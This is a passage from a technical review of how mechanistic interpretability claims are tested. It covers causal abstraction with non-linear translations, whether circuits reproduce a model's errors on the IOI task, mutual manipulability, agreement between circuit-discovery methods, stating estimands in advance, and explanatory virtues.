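A network rarely stores a variable in a single neuron, so researchers convert an activation into new coordinates, swap one or more of them, and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search usually learns a rotation, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect score on the test is no evidence about how a network works if any reversible translation is allowed. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some translation will match the two. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. The translation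 can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, and after a swap it can supply whatever activation leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such translations in practice. They tested Pythia models on the IOI task, using an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names occur. With a flexible translation, models with random weights scored 100% at every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model begins to learn the task only around step 3,000. The choice of translation also affected conclusions about where variables are located. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, rotations made the variables look much harder to find in the third layer, but a flexible translation removed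 this difference.

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that researchers should allow only linear translations, which include rotations. The Pythia experiment gives this some support, since linear translations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, in which case a linear test could reject a correct algorithm. They see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

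They also note that their theorem shows only that a matching translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is therefore a partial defence. Those inputs would have to differ in kind from the training examples, because the perfect scores for random networks came from held-out examples of the same kind.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear translations can also mislead. Their example was a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take a singular verb ("the man is") and feminine subjects take a plural one ("the woman are"). A translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation made Pythia-1B appear to implement this rule. The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular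 or plural. The translation joined the two, so swapping the gender also pushed the verb toward singular or plural. This resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, except that the model may normally use both directions, for unrelated purposes.

The same thing happened with a more plausible claim. Rotations had failed to find the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible translation did find it. When the researchers removed the two directions it had found, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that other components might have compensated. But the researchers could also use the supposed carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the model was using it to carry.

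Showing that a network matches an algorithm does not identify the components that run the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the two can agree under corresponding interventions, but that this does not establish where the network represents each variable. A claim about location also requires each variable to have a separate part of the network.

Causal abstraction meets the first requirement if the researcher states the algorithm, the location and the permitted translations in advance. Claims can also fail its test, as one did when rotations failed on the carried 1. But distributed alignment search fails the second requirement because it maximises the score that researchers then report. Removing the directions afterwards, as *Parasite Features* did, is a better check because the search had not optimised for that result.

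### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A model's own errors provide a test that needs neither a proposed algorithm nor a known circuit. If a circuit produces the model's choices, it should produce the wrong ones as well as the right ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) divided prompts into those the full model gets right and those it gets wrong, then measured how often a circuit matched the model's choice in each group.

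On IOI, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its mistakes. The circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested came fairly close to always choosing the right name. The table shows how many of the model's right and wrong choices each circuit reproduced.

| Circuit | Right choices (mean ablation) | Errors (mean ablation) | Right choices (resample) | Errors (resample) |
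|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-traced, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the hand-traced circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956, but it missed 85% of the model's errors. The three automated searches all optimised for matching the model's full output, including its mistakes, so a search objective biased towards correct answers can't explain their results.

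Circuits may reproduce a smaller share of wrong answers than right ones because models tend to choose wrong answers by narrow margins, which any small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers chosen by equally narrow margins, this gap shrank or reversed on some multiple-choice science questions, but it remained for every circuit on IOI. Too few errors in the search examples could also explain the gap, but it persisted in one setting with Gemma-2 where 38% of those examples were errors. There, a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

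Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-traced IOI circuit was missing. They restored the outputs of omitted heads at particular positions in the sentence, one at a time, and kept those that helped most. After 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the repeated name, with the same small drop in agreement on right answers, reproduced 20.4%.

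The search selected the additions for reproducing errors, so the rise to 75.1% is not an independent test of the enlarged circuit. The follow-up experiments are more informative. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. The researchers then changed the information that the added heads retrieved from the object in the sentence, for example by substituting "snack" for "bone", and the correct name again scored higher in 107 of these cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. This suggests that the object word influences which name the model suppresses, which the published account of the circuit had left out.

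Zhang and colleagues describe reproducing the model's errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. If a circuit gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, the circuit must lack something that determined the model's choice. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a circuit can make the same mistake by a different computation. On IOI there is only one wrong name to choose, so a crude preference for that name will reproduce some errors by luck. The result also depends on the type of ablation, as the table shows.

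Whether the test is necessary depends on the claim. An account of how a cash register adds up prices can be correct without mentioning a loose wire that occasionally makes it show the wrong total. Similarly, a researcher who claims only to explain how a model succeeds at a task could argue that the explanation doesn't need to cover the model's errors, but someone auditing the model for failures could not make that argument.

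This standard does well on all three requirements. Researchers can sort the prompts before the search, few searches select for errors specifically, and most published IOI circuits fail it. Its main limitation is that it needs tasks with enough errors. Zhang and colleagues left out the year-completion task because earlier work had reported no errors on it, and MIB's addition task because the public test data contained only seven errors.

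### Changing the behaviour to see which parts change

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a two-way test, which he called mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Ablation and patching test the first condition. To test the second, a neuroscientist might give someone a memory task and record which brain areas become more active.

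The two halves of the standard rule out different components. In a cash register, disconnecting the beeper doesn't change the total, so the beeper fails the first half. Cutting the power changes the total, but the current stays the same whichever items are rung up, so the power supply fails the second half. The adding unit passes both.

The simplest way to do the second half in a language model is to change the prompt and see whether the component's activation changes. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a chosen task) would allow a stronger version. To test a proposed circuit for IOI, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of the model to answer with the repeated name instead, and another copy, for the same number of steps, on something unrelated. If the circuit produces the behaviour, the first copy should differ from the original mainly in the circuit's components, and more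 there than in an equal number of other components of the same size. The second copy should not show this pattern.

The researcher would have to give each component its original input and check whether its output had changed. Comparing activations directly would be misleading, because a change in one early head alters the input to every later component. The researcher could also restore the original weights in the circuit alone and see whether the model gives its original answers again.

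Such an experiment could meet all three requirements, since the search would have used neither the new training nor the changes it caused. But a negative result would be hard to interpret, because training might leave the circuit intact and add a step after it that reverses the choice. A positive result would also be ambiguous if the circuit's components were the easiest to modify.

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection to the second half of Craver's test. To show that one thing causes another, an experimenter should change the first without directly changing the second. But a behaviour consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change how a register adds without changing some of its parts. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that every intervention on the whole is therefore "fat-handed", meaning it acts on the whole and on some of its parts at once. If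 so, a change in a part can't show that the behaviour influenced it.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich revised the account in 2021. On their reading, the two experiments show that a part lies on a causal path between the behaviour's input and its output. This avoids the objection, since it doesn't require a whole to act on its own parts. But it also makes the test less distinctive for neural networks, where changing the prompt, recording the component and then patching it is already standard practice. The fine-tuning experiment would still add something, because it changes the network itself and not only the activations on particular prompts.

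### Agreement between different methods

A claim is more credible if several methods support it, provided they don't share weaknesses. Suppose two methods each select an irrelevant component 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will select it only 4% of the time. If their errors come from the same bad replacement value, both will select it 20% of the time, so the second method adds no evidence.

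The toolkit CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports six measures for each circuit:

- how much of the behaviour remains when activations outside the circuit come from the contrast prompt;
- how much remains when everything outside it is ablated;
- how similar the circuits are when the search runs again on other samples of prompts;
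- how well the score holds up when the prompts change, for example through paraphrasing;
- how far the circuit beats others of the same size that are random or have the largest weights;
- how well it works on a related task.

Five of these six measures depend on the circuit's output while the researcher overwrites the rest of the network, so one flaw in the overwriting could affect all five. The sixth measures the similarity between repeated searches, but a search with a consistent bias will return similar circuits every time.

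Comparing circuits from methods that work differently is more informative. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and counted how many of 15 published heads appeared among each method's top 15 components.

| Method | Faithfulness (patching) | Faithfulness (ablation) | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
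| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

The three versions of EAP all estimate effects from gradients, so their agreement adds little evidence. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network, without using gradients or contrast prompts. It scored well on faithfulness but found none of the published heads. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had left running and so could not have included in their circuit. CD-T's list, the published circuit, or both might be incomplete.

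ACDC produces a set of connections whose size varies, and Seth and colleagues attribute its poor result partly to their protocol, which forced that set into a fixed number of components. Disagreement between methods is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which method is wrong. To use agreement as a standard, a researcher would have to choose the methods beforehand and say how much overlap would be enough.

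### Naming the quantity in advance

Researchers can't tell whether a test supports a claim until they know exactly what the claim is. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want them to specify three things. The estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes researchers may make to the model. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, which matters because several circuits may pass the same test.

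For a circuit $C$, the estimand might be

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, m(x) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z_C = z_C(x'))) \,\big]$$

This is the average fall in the output measure $m$ over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ when the circuit's activations $z_C$ are replaced with their values on contrast prompts $x'$. To write it out, the researcher has to specify the prompts, the measure and the replacement values, which a claim like "These heads are responsible for IOI" leaves unspecified.

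Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of claim, using refusal as an example. The weakest is that an activation predicts whether a model refuses a request. A stronger claim is that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The strongest is that a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of a claim largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than false findings.

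They place necessity at the strongest level because it concerns what would have happened on a given prompt. This is easier to test in a neural network than in a brain, since a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only one activation. The researcher still has to specify the replacement value and which other components may respond to it.

Stating the estimand satisfies the first requirement but neither of the others. A researcher can still define faithfulness precisely, search for the circuit that maximises it and report the maximum. Stating the estimand does make it harder to change the question after a bad result.

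### Better explanations and more useful ones

When two explanations fit the same results, scientists often prefer the simpler one, or the one that also explains something else. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect such preferences, which philosophers call explanatory virtues, into a framework for interpretability. They mention a case in which two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid.

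One of their virtues comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score:

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the complexity of the explanation $E$. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score. By this standard the IOI circuit does poorly, because Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of its connections with little effect on faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit research in general values accuracy and testable predictions, but does little to connect one circuit with another or to find general laws.

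These virtues don't yet amount to a test, because researchers can measure and weigh them differently. For example, whether a circuit of 26 attention heads is simpler than one of 200 MLP neurons depends on whether researchers count components or weights. There are fewer heads, but in GPT-2 small each head has about 197,000 weights and each neuron about 1,500, so the heads contain roughly 5.1 million weights in total and the neurons 0.3 million.

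Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest. These turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that the model's accuracy is at least a certain level. Running the model on every possible input would prove its exact accuracy but explain nothing. A correct explanation allows a much shorter proof because it identifies what can be ignored, while a wrong one should give a weak guarantee or none. The guarantee is close to an independent standard because it applies to the intact model and doesn't depend on replacing activations. But nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

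Others would judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for judging methods by their results on practical tasks instead of by internal scores, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. They call this pragmatic interpretability, and would choose tasks where success would mean progress towards a larger goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this kind of usefulness as one virtue among several.

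Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task matters only if it carries over to the real one, which depends on whether the method has found something that stays the same in both. They cite classifiers that were built on sparse-autoencoder features and failed when the data changed. A pragmatist could answer that a better choice of tasks, including some with changed data, would have exposed the failure.

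Usefulness meets the three requirements more easily than most of the alternatives. A researcher can choose the task and the passing score beforehand, the result doesn't reuse the faithfulness score, and a method can clearly fail. However, usefulness tests whether an intervention works, and an intervention can work without a correct account of the mechanism. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on targeted edits to a model's knowledge. Hase and colleagues found that edits to a fact could succeed in layers that didn't appear to store it. A practical result supports a claim about essential components only if choosing other components, with the same effort and the same size of change, gives a worse result.
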